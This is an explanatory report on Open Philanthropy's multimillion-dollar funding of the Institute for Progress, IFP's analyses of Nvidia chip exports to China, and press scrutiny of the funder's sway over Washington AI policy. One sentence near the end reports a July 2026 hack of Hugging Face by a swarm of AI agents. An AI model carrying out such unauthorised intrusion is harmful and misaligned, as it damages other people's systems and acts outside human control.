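# Open Philanthropy's Funding of the Institute for Progress and Press Scrutiny of It

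## The grants and what they paid for

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank on innovation policy, the rules and public spending that affect how fast science and technology advance. Open Philanthropy was among IFP's first donors, and IFP went on to become a prominent advocate of limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Starting in October 2023, Politico and other outlets argued that Open Philanthropy's money was steering American AI policy. The two main articles that month, in Politico and Semafor, were about other grantees and did not name IFP. Applying their argument to IFP first requires knowing how much Open Philanthropy gave, on what terms, and how badly IFP needed the money.

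### The funder and the think tank

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff choose causes and grantees and then "recommend" grants, and Good Ventures is the main source of the money. On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In a press release that day, Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change to its move from one main partner to several large donors, and said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

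Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded IFP and run it together. They legally established it in 2021 and launched it publicly in January 2022 with the essay "Progress is a policy choice". IFP's *Team* page lists five policy areas: metascience (how institutions fund and organise science), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. IFP's work on AI chips falls under emerging technology. Its staff publish research, brief congressional offices and give federal agencies technical help.

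Stapp and Watney also lead IFP's sister group, IFP Action. The two groups are separate because of tax law. IFP is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but it can spend only a limited amount on lobbying. IFP Action falls under section 501(c)(4), which allows far more lobbying but gives donors no deduction.

### The two awards

The first award came in October 2021, three months before the public launch. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records $2,215,000 over 18 months for research and advocacy on policies relevant to several of the funder's own areas, such as immigration and scientific research. The sum was originally smaller. It was $1.6 million in July 2022, according to *Institute for Progress*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most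 good, many of whose members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI). Open Philanthropy revised its figure that September.

Open Philanthropy describes the second award, from March 2023, as three grants totalling $9,341,660 over three years for general support. The two awards together come to $11,556,660, which is about 0.3 percent of all the money Open Philanthropy had directed by late 2025 and a very large sum for a think tank with 16 employees.

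A recipient may spend general support on any of its work, but may spend a project grant only on a task agreed with the funder. IFP has received both. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave it a $248,730 project grant to build a platform where federal agencies could meet researchers who study science itself. IFP says on its website that "the vast majority" of its funding is general support. The 2021 award falls somewhere between the two, because its stated purpose was broad enough to cover most of what a new think tank would do.

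These terms weaken the press's argument in one respect, because a funder that wanted to dictate a think tank's conclusions would find a project grant more useful. But they also support it, because general support pays for whatever the grantee takes up later, so Open Philanthropy's money can't be separated from the chip research. Even a grant for immigration work alone would have freed other money for chip research.

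Both awards came from Open Philanthropy's innovation policy programme. Its programme on risks from advanced AI belongs to a different branch of the organisation, which covers global catastrophic risks. This is decent evidence that the grantmakers meant to support work on science funding and visas, at a time when IFP had little to do with AI, but it is not evidence of how IFP spent the money.

Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress* preserves an earlier version of the 2023 entry, which gives a single grant of $7,800,000 and describes IFP's subjects as high-skill immigration, metascience and biosecurity. In the later version, which Longterm Wiki's *Institute for Progress* reproduces in full, the sum is $9,341,660, biotechnology has replaced biosecurity, and the list ends with "other emerging technologies". These changes do not establish that Open Philanthropy added the extra $1.5 million for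 AI, because the list describes IFP's work and both versions give the grant's purpose as general support. They do show that, by the time someone rewrote the entry, Open Philanthropy knew IFP had moved into emerging technology and was willing to say so.

The extra $1,541,660 most likely went to IFP Action, the think tank's lobbying arm, and the other $7.8 million to the think tank itself. IFP Action received exactly $1,541,660 in contributions in 2023, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax returns. The public version of the return withholds donors' names, but an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

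IFP Action already had a link to the same donors. Cause IQ's *Ifp Action* lists a $500,000 grant for immigration reform from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) whose board includes Moskovitz and Tuna. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists IFP Action as a recipient in more than one year. Neither of the two entries described above mentions the $500,000. It may be a separate gift, so $11,556,660 is best read as a minimum.

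### Grants since 2023

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy folded its innovation policy work into a larger fund, committing at least $120 million over three years to speeding up economic growth and scientific progress and lowering the cost of living (Berger and Reid, 2025, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*). Good Ventures put in $60 million, and other donors, including Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, matched it. IFP is an obvious candidate for this money, since its two awards make up roughly half of the "over $20 million" that Open Philanthropy had by then spent on innovation policy.

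The public record does not make clear whether the fund has paid IFP. It has paid others. Longterm Wiki lists $1,100,000 in May 2025 for Convergent Research, which sets up scientific institutes with a single technical goal. A spring 2026 copy of the same database counts two grants to IFP besides the 2023 award. One must be the October 2021 award. The other could be the Action Fund's immigration money or a renewal, which would make sense because three years of support from March 2023 ran out in March 2026.

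### How far IFP depended on the money

Spread evenly over three years, Open Philanthropy's $9,341,660 comes to about $3.11 million a year, slightly more than the $3.08 million IFP spent in 2023. By this rough calculation, Open Philanthropy could have covered IFP's entire budget.

The real position was less extreme, and IFP's annual tax return, the Form 990, shows why. Grantable, a database built from such returns, gives these totals:

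| Year | Revenue | Spending | Total assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $970,114 | $1,201,769 | $1,531,455 |
| 2023 | $8,198,072 | $3,079,238 | $6,919,451 |
| 2024 | $1,075,917 | $3,597,698 | $3,943,124 |

IFP uses accrual accounting, under which a charity normally counts a firm multi-year pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it. A three-year pledge therefore raises revenue only in the first year, though the cash arrives over all three. This is why IFP's reported revenue rose sharply in 2023 and fell sharply in 2024, even though it neither had a windfall nor nearly ran out of money. Spending is a better guide to IFP's size, and it rose throughout.

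Charities record the unpaid part of a pledge in their accounts as money owed to them. According to Siviq, others owed IFP $5,212,051 at the end of 2023 and $2,600,000 at the end of 2024. A pledge of $7.8 million in three yearly instalments of $2.6 million would leave $5.2 million outstanding after the first payment and $2.6 million after the second, which is very close to the reported amounts, though the return does not identify the payer.

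If that reading is right, Open Philanthropy's money covered about 84 percent of IFP's spending in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024. Almost none of the remaining $1.5 million went into the think tank's budget. IFP Action spent $393,065 over the two years and, according to Siviq, still held $1.3 million at the end of 2024.

These percentages are estimates because Open Philanthropy has not published a payment schedule, and a grantee can save an instalment in one year and spend it in another. The three grants may also have started at different times. Open Philanthropy is still a major donor under any plausible schedule. IFP recorded $949,304 in contributions in 2024, about a quarter of what it spent that year. Without the 2023 award, it would have had to find several new donors quickly or lay off staff.

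The returns give much less detail about what the money bought. Pay and benefits took 65 percent of spending in 2024. The seven best-paid people included the two founders, two immigration specialists, an infrastructure fellow, an editor and Tim Fist, who directed emerging technology policy. IFP also gave Dartmouth College $189,139 for research. The return lists all $2,868,554 of programme spending under one programme, so an outsider cannot work out what share went to AI, let alone to chips.

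IFP spent little on lobbying as the law defines it. It reported $46,130 in 2024, against a legal limit of $329,885, and IFP Action spent $107,500 on government relations. The legal definition excludes most reports and briefings, which are how think tanks usually influence policy.

### The other funders

IFP's early donors came from the same few circles. Pablo's forum entry, *Institute for Progress*, lists Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for ambitious projects; the brothers Patrick and John Collison; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's vehicle for giving to effective altruist causes, gave another $480,000. Cause IQ's *Institute for Progress* also lists $300,000 from Building a Stronger Future, a Bankman-Fried family foundation. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the young think tank lost a source of money that had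 mattered to it. Open Philanthropy's much larger second award followed four months later. No published source connects the two events, but the timing helps explain how Open Philanthropy came to provide so much of IFP's budget.

IFP's later list of funders is more conventional. Its website thanks Sloan, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation alongside Open Philanthropy. All of them fund many kinds of policy research. Giving Green's *Institute for Progress* (2025) announced a planned grant for work on energy permits and electricity transmission, from a fund that supports climate groups. So IFP had begun to diversify its funding by the end of 2025, but its website gives no amounts, which makes it impossible to judge how far.

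### What Open Philanthropy has said about the results

Open Philanthropy has published little about why it backed IFP. The two grant entries are a few sentences each and state a purpose without arguing for it. The closest thing to an argument is the general case Berger and Reid made for the new fund in 2025. They argue that new ideas drive long-run growth, that science agencies overload researchers with paperwork and prefer safe projects to bold ones, and that a donor who helps remove such obstacles can do a great deal of good with modest sums. They call Open Philanthropy one of IFP's "founding donors" and say the think tank quickly became a leading research hub in Washington.

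As proof of results, Berger and Reid cite one example, IFP's 2023 partnership with the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American basic research, to test new ways of funding risky projects with large potential benefits. This was a real achievement for an organisation launched less than two years earlier. But Berger and Reid, who had a fund to promote, do not ask whether the agency would have run such trials anyway. They also do not mention IFP's work on AI, which was well under way by March 2025. In its annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy claimed "material signs" of impact from its early grants in general.

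Open Philanthropy appears to have published no evaluation of its grants to IFP. Grantmakers have no duty to publish one, and many never do, but an evaluation might have shown what Open Philanthropy hoped to achieve and whether that included export controls on chips. When Giving Green funded a single IFP project, it listed the tasks it was paying for and explained why it thought IFP would do them well, but there is no comparable account of Open Philanthropy's $11.6 million.

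## The Institute for Progress's work on AI chips

IFP began publishing a series of reports on AI in June 2024, fifteen months after Open Philanthropy's second award. Its best-known reports are about chip sales to China, which it has mostly opposed.

### How chip controls work

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments can restrict it more easily than ideas or data because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, has almost 90 percent of the capacity for making the most advanced chips. Developers also need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for the biggest models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed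 out.

American export controls require companies to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to sell China chips above certain performance thresholds. The main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area.

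Any threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design just below it. The first controls, in October 2022, limited processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, as Gregory Allen explained in testimony to Congress. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and sold it in China for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but very fast memory. Processing power matters most for training a model, but memory speed matters most for running it afterward, which is called inference. The H20 was therefore legal to sell even though it ran inference about 20 percent faster than the banned H100.

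### IFP's AI staff

Tim Fist came to IFP from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and had earlier worked for an AI hardware company. The first report IFP lists by Fist dates from June 2024. Saif Khan had been the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI and had worked on semiconductor policy at the White House. Khan's first listed reports date from October 2025. Neither biography gives a starting date, so both may have joined somewhat before their first reports.

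Fist's first IFP reports were about building AI faster. The series *Compute in America*, which ran from June 2024 to February 2025, proposed ways to build giant data centres quickly in the United States. Later papers called for more federal spending on AI research and for a programme to open up far more data to AI developers. IFP therefore wants the United States to build AI quickly and China to have fewer chips.

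### The H20 report

In April 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had 1.3 million H20s on order, worth about $16 billion. In *The H20 Problem*, published on 15 April, IFP argued that BIS could stop the order without writing a new rule. Existing rules banned the sale of such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", which the rules define by its total performance.

IFP gave two reasons to expect that use. To stay under the limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each, which makes little sense because AI work benefits so much from having chips together. IFP also thought Tencent had probably broken the rule already, because training its Hunyuan-Large model within the limit would have taken at least four months. The second reason is weaker, since Tencent had not disclosed its training time and, by IFP's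 own account, the Chinese company DeepSeek took four months to train a model of similar size.

IFP recommended that BIS send Nvidia a letter halting the sale, add memory speed to the thresholds, and reward chipmakers for adding a feature that checks which country a chip is in. It also wanted a technical team inside government to spot such gaps sooner.

Nvidia disclosed almost immediately that the government had restricted the H20 over the same concern about supercomputers. IFP's report can't have caused the restriction, because Nvidia's securities filing dated the first notice to 9 April, six days before IFP published. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that opposed the restriction. That summer the administration began licensing H20 sales, a reversal that Phenomenal World (2025) credited to personal lobbying of President Trump by Jensen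 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Chinese regulators then told the country's companies not to buy the chip.

### The Blackwell report and its main estimate

The next dispute was over the B30A, a chip that Nvidia reportedly planned to make for China from its newest generation, Blackwell. According to press reports, it would have half the performance of the flagship B300 at about half the price. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, argued that the lower performance would not hold Chinese labs back, because a buyer could link twice as many chips. They calculated that a Chinese lab would pay only about 20 percent more than an American one for a cluster of equal performance.

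They then estimated how many chips each country would make in 2026, counting each chip as a fraction of a B300 based on its processing performance. The stock of Nvidia's AI chips was equal to 1.02 million B300s at the end of 2024, and the company's revenue implied another 2.31 million in 2025, for a total of about 3.34 million. They assumed the stock would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, to 7.68 million, an increase of 4.34 million. Nvidia used 63 percent of TSMC's capacity for a packaging step that almost all American AI chips need, so they divided 4.34 million by 0.63 and got 6.89 million for the whole American industry.

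The American total depends most on the assumed growth rate. If Nvidia's stock only doubled, the total would fall to 5.3 million, and if the stock grew 2.6-fold, the total would be 8.5 million. Nvidia's share matters less. A share of 55 percent instead of 63 would give a total of 7.9 million.

For Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, IFP used two outside forecasts, 62,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. These are 0.9 and 2.3 percent of 6.89 million, which IFP rounded to "1–2%". Huawei remains far behind under any reasonable change to the inputs. Even the higher forecast is only 3 percent of the lower American total. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put its computing power at only 4 percent of Nvidia's.

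IFP's headline figure is much less stable. Adamson and colleagues averaged the two Huawei forecasts and added 50% for other Chinese firms, which gave 167,000. They assumed that American buyers would get three quarters of American output, or 5.17 million, and calculated a 31-fold American lead if no foreign chips reached China. The table shows four of their nine scenarios, all of which assume that chipmakers can serve China without taking chips from American buyers. The last column repeats the calculation with Chinese output doubled.

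| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China (B300-equivalents) | American lead | Lead if China makes twice as many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 0 | 31x | 15x |
| No sales, 4 percent of chips smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7x | 8.5x |
| China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0x | 3.5x |
| China buys 45 percent | 1.95 million | 2.4x | 2.3x |

IFP's summary compares a 31-fold lead with one of "less than 4x", but the 31-fold figure assumes perfect enforcement. The 11.7-fold lead is a fairer starting point because its 4 percent smuggling rate comes from an estimate of what China smuggled in 2024. Legal sales would still cut that lead by about two thirds. Once sales begin, the lead depends mainly on how much China buys and hardly at all on Chinese production. The 26 percent figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls,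 while the 45 percent figure assumes heavy stockpiling.

A lead in total compute may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a country far behind in total could still equip one leading lab. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the American lead at the end of 2025 at only threefold by number of chips, 14.3 million to 4.6 million, and argued that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute in one place.

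Adamson and colleagues advised against selling the B30A. They also wanted the United States and its allies to police sales of high-bandwidth memory more strictly and to stop selling China the remaining lithography machines that can make AI chips. These machines print circuits onto silicon. In early November 2025, Trump said the most advanced chips would go to nobody "other than the United States", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025).

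### The H200

The administration then considered the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. On 7 December 2025 IFP published *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* It reused the nine scenarios but assumed lower Chinese demand, because Hopper chips give about 70 percent as much training per dollar as Blackwells.

The new difficulty was comparing the two generations. Blackwells can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less accurate, while Hoppers need at least 8 bits. Because nobody knew how widely developers would adopt 4-bit calculation, IFP gave a range. With no sales or smuggling, the American lead would be 21-fold if developers stayed with 8 bits and 49-fold if they switched. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold. IFP concluded that these sales would erode the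 American lead even if Blackwells stayed off the market.

The government did the opposite. Trump announced in December that the United States would allow H200 sales, and in January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it would judge applications case by case. The rule capped exports at half the volume sold for use in the United States and required sellers to certify that their exports would not cause shortages for American customers.

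BIS did not explain how to test that last condition, so IFP proposed a method in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (March 2026). IFP conceded to supporters of the sales that it had found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s would deprive Americans, most of whom had moved on to newer chips. But it found strong evidence that making new H200s would. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a Blackwell B200 needs eight, so 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is more than twice as fast, the United States would lose 1.7 units of processing power for every unit China gained. That figure assumes that memory makers can't increase supply at all, which was nearly true in early 2026. IFP recommended that BIS demand private data on orders and prices before granting licences.

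By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia didn't begin shipping until that summer, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping after sales of $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, that is about 89,000 chips, far fewer than BIS had approved.

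The same month, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres, a practice that Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls a major loophole in the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. In late 2026, Nvidia could still legally sell H200s with a licence, but it was not selling any.

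### The case against controls

Critics' first objection to the controls is lost revenue. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that Chinese sales pay for American research into next-generation chips, and that a ban gives those customers to Chinese chipmakers, who then improve faster. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a similar case. On this view, it is safer to keep China dependent on American chips.

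IFP replies that Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so a chip that China can't buy goes to another customer. It says Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so American sales add to China's supply without taking Huawei's customers. IFP also expects Beijing to protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does, and the Chinese ban on buying H20s supports this.

These answers are convincing for 2025 and 2026, but less so for the longer term. Rhodium Group projected that under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 would be 17-fold if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly. If a ban speeds up Chinese chipmaking, as ITIF expects, much of the benefit could disappear within a few years. IFP's remedy is to restrict chipmaking machines too, which needs the cooperation of allied governments. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining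 chip* (2026) doubts that export controls are enough on their own, partly because of smuggling.

Another objection is that a temporary lead is worth much less if superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is decades away than if it is close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* made this argument in February 2026. IFP's chip reports don't depend on superintelligence, because IFP argues in them that more compute gives a country better models, more AI companies and more customers. Still, the case for giving up billions in sales is far stronger if AI will soon speed up its own development, a possibility IFP raises only briefly. By December 2026 Rhodium Group thought that AI able to build its successors without human help "may be nearing", which weakens the objection.

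### Evidence of influence

Many people in the debate rely on IFP's estimates. David Feith of the Hudson Institute quoted the 6.89 million and "1%-2%" figures to Congress in June 2026. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* used the Huawei range to calculate that 900,000 H200s would equal about two years of Chinese production. Freifeld's Reuters article *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* quoted Fist's warning that B30A sales would be "functionally ending the export control regime".

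It is much harder to show that IFP changed a decision. The government restricted the H20 before IFP's report came out, and went against IFP's advice that summer and again in December 2025. IFP most plausibly influenced the refusal to sell Blackwells, which came soon after a widely discussed IFP report. But former officials were making the same argument, and Trump was negotiating a trade truce with China. The January 2026 rule reflected a worry about American supply that IFP had raised repeatedly, though IFP traced the provision to bills in Congress. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the remote-access rule, which followed leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The most direct account of anyone changing Trump's mind on chips is of Huang doing so over the H20.

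## The press's argument about Open Philanthropy and AI policy

Reporters who first looked into Open Philanthropy's funding in Washington focused on the regulation of AI models, not chips. On 13 October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and Congress was considering its first major AI laws, Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

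### What the reporters found

Bordelon wrote mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists, called fellows, to work for a time in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows. Each of the three senators who led on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Others worked for congressional committees and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

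Bordelon also listed grants to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend both. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) several grants, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre, who later called for licensing advanced AI.

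A week later, Semafor published *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), which described three new groups and put Open Philanthropy's total spending on preventing harm from AI at more than $330 million. Only one of the three, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had a known link to that money, through another grantee. The founder of the second was paying for it himself, and the third had anonymous donors. Matsakis also wrote that some of the new groups wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China.

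Politico ran four follow-ups that December. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six more AI fellows in the Senate. Another article described RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* covered lawmakers' objections to a planned federal research partnership with RAND. In the last, a long feature titled *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the spread of effective altruists through Washington "an epic infiltration".

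IFP does not appear in the two October articles or in Politico's articles of 3, 26 and 30 December. Their argument about Open Philanthropy has five premises:

1. Its money is large and concentrated.
2. The people it pays for hold posts where officials make policy.
3. They push long-term risks from AI ahead of the harm AI does now.
4. The funder has financial and personal ties to AI companies that could gain from the policies.
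5. The public and lawmakers know little about these ties.

### The money

The grants that Bordelon itemised for CSET, RAND and Horizon total about $115 million, of which CSET received $97 million. By the end of December, Politico wrote of "hundreds of millions" for think tanks and staffing programmes, more than the grants it had named add up to. Semafor's broader total of $330 million presumably includes work not aimed at Congress, such as $16.5 million for a research centre at Berkeley.

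Even so, these were large sums for a small field. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's budget. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not tell Bordelon how much more it had spent on Horizon's fellows since the first grant. Good Ventures, which pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023 alone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that funding for AI policy staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" because people in technology who disagreed had no organisations of their own.

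That was a fair description of 2023, but it soon stopped being true. *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (Bordelon, 2024) reported that two nonprofits worried about extinction from AI each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. Five big technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Later in 2024, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign against strict AI rules by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch.

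### Access to policymaking

The fellows worked in important offices. Open Philanthropy said on its website that their work would include "drafting legislation", and at least two of them attended a Senate forum on AI that was closed to the press. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues in which their funders had a stake.

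Levine replied that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon was being set up. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, test applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it also said that applicants need not hold any particular worldview.

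The fellows' effect on policy is much less clear. None of these articles identifies a clause in a bill that exists because of a Horizon fellow. Several offices said that senior staff supervised their fellows, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. Congress was also short of technical staff, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and several other organisations were supplying them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which ran the industry-backed fellowship, placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies that year. Horizon gave it $150,000 towards the new AI group, and Stretton objected to that programme too.

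The evidence about RAND is stronger. In a letter to Matheny released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order, especially for the section on reporting and safety tests for advanced models. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made in Senate testimony. RAND said it had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz opposed the order and had a political reason to emphasize RAND's role. But the Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had "informed" the coming order and new export controls.

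RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its conclusions. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone" in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, saying that RAND had advised policymakers for decades. Nevo is right that advising policymakers is ordinary work for a think tank. But neither addressed the choice of subject, and a $15.5 million gift for two subjects will produce more research on them whatever the researchers conclude.

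### Long-term risks and present harms

The main critics Politico cited on this point were two computer scientists who work on the harm AI already does. Deborah Raji of Berkeley studies how AI can harm marginalised communities, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Both feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, privacy and misinformation. They were competing with Open Philanthropy's grantees for lawmakers' attention, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as expertise.

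Hiday answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic and immediate risks at the same time. Levine said Open Philanthropy also funded many groups that did not share its concern about catastrophe. Venkatasubramanian thought it unrealistic to take up both kinds of risk, because Congress would get only "one shot" at AI before losing interest. Representative Ted Lieu gave some support to that view when he told Politico that very few people were asking him to regulate biased facial recognition.

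A funder can shape research by telling grantees what to study or conclude, or by selecting grantees who already hold views it favours. Nearly all the evidence here points to selection. The exception is an account from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher formerly at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who told Politico that managers there pressed staff to study "global catastrophic biological risks" to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first such grant, in 2016. Even in Connell's account, the pressure came from managers guessing what the funder wanted, and it concerned biology, not AI.

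Open Philanthropy's grantees may have captured Congress's attention, but they didn't hold it. In April 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path". His co-chair, Lieu, was no longer convinced that Congress had to restrict advanced models.

The critics' description of these risks as science fiction has become harder to defend. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI called in Redwood Research, an Open Philanthropy grantee, to help analyse the breach. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs the funder, told Smith (2026) that its early bets on AI safety now "look quite prescient". Berger isn't a neutral judge, and a hacking incident is far less serious than extinction, but lawmakers now have evidence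 that uncontrolled AI agents are dangerous.

### Ties to AI companies

Bordelon documented many connections to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-person board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. VentureBeat added that Karnofsky had been on OpenAI's board until 2021. Matheny had just joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, though RAND said the position gave him no financial interest.

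Levine said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the funder or its grantees. Levine also said that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

Whether these ties amount to a conflict of interest depends partly on who would gain from the policies. The disputed policy in 2023 was licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed it, and Alstott had sent a detailed plan for it to about 40 congressional staff. Raji argued that few companies could meet the requirements, so licensing would entrench the leading companies. Levine disagreed, arguing that the rules would cover only the most powerful models, so OpenAI and Anthropic would bear the costs while start-ups with less dangerous systems would avoid them.

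Levine's argument works for a start-up that stays small, but not for one that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would need a licence too and would have less money to spend on getting one. Raji was therefore right that licensing could protect the leading companies from their most serious challengers. But while Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy backed licensing to enrich Anthropic. Hanson offered a simpler explanation, that many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than many.

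### Anthropic's stock market listing

Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go "back into our philanthropic work". In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The stake had grown to about $500 million by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The stake was worth billions when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Levine would not name the nonprofit, so it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving will distribute the money.

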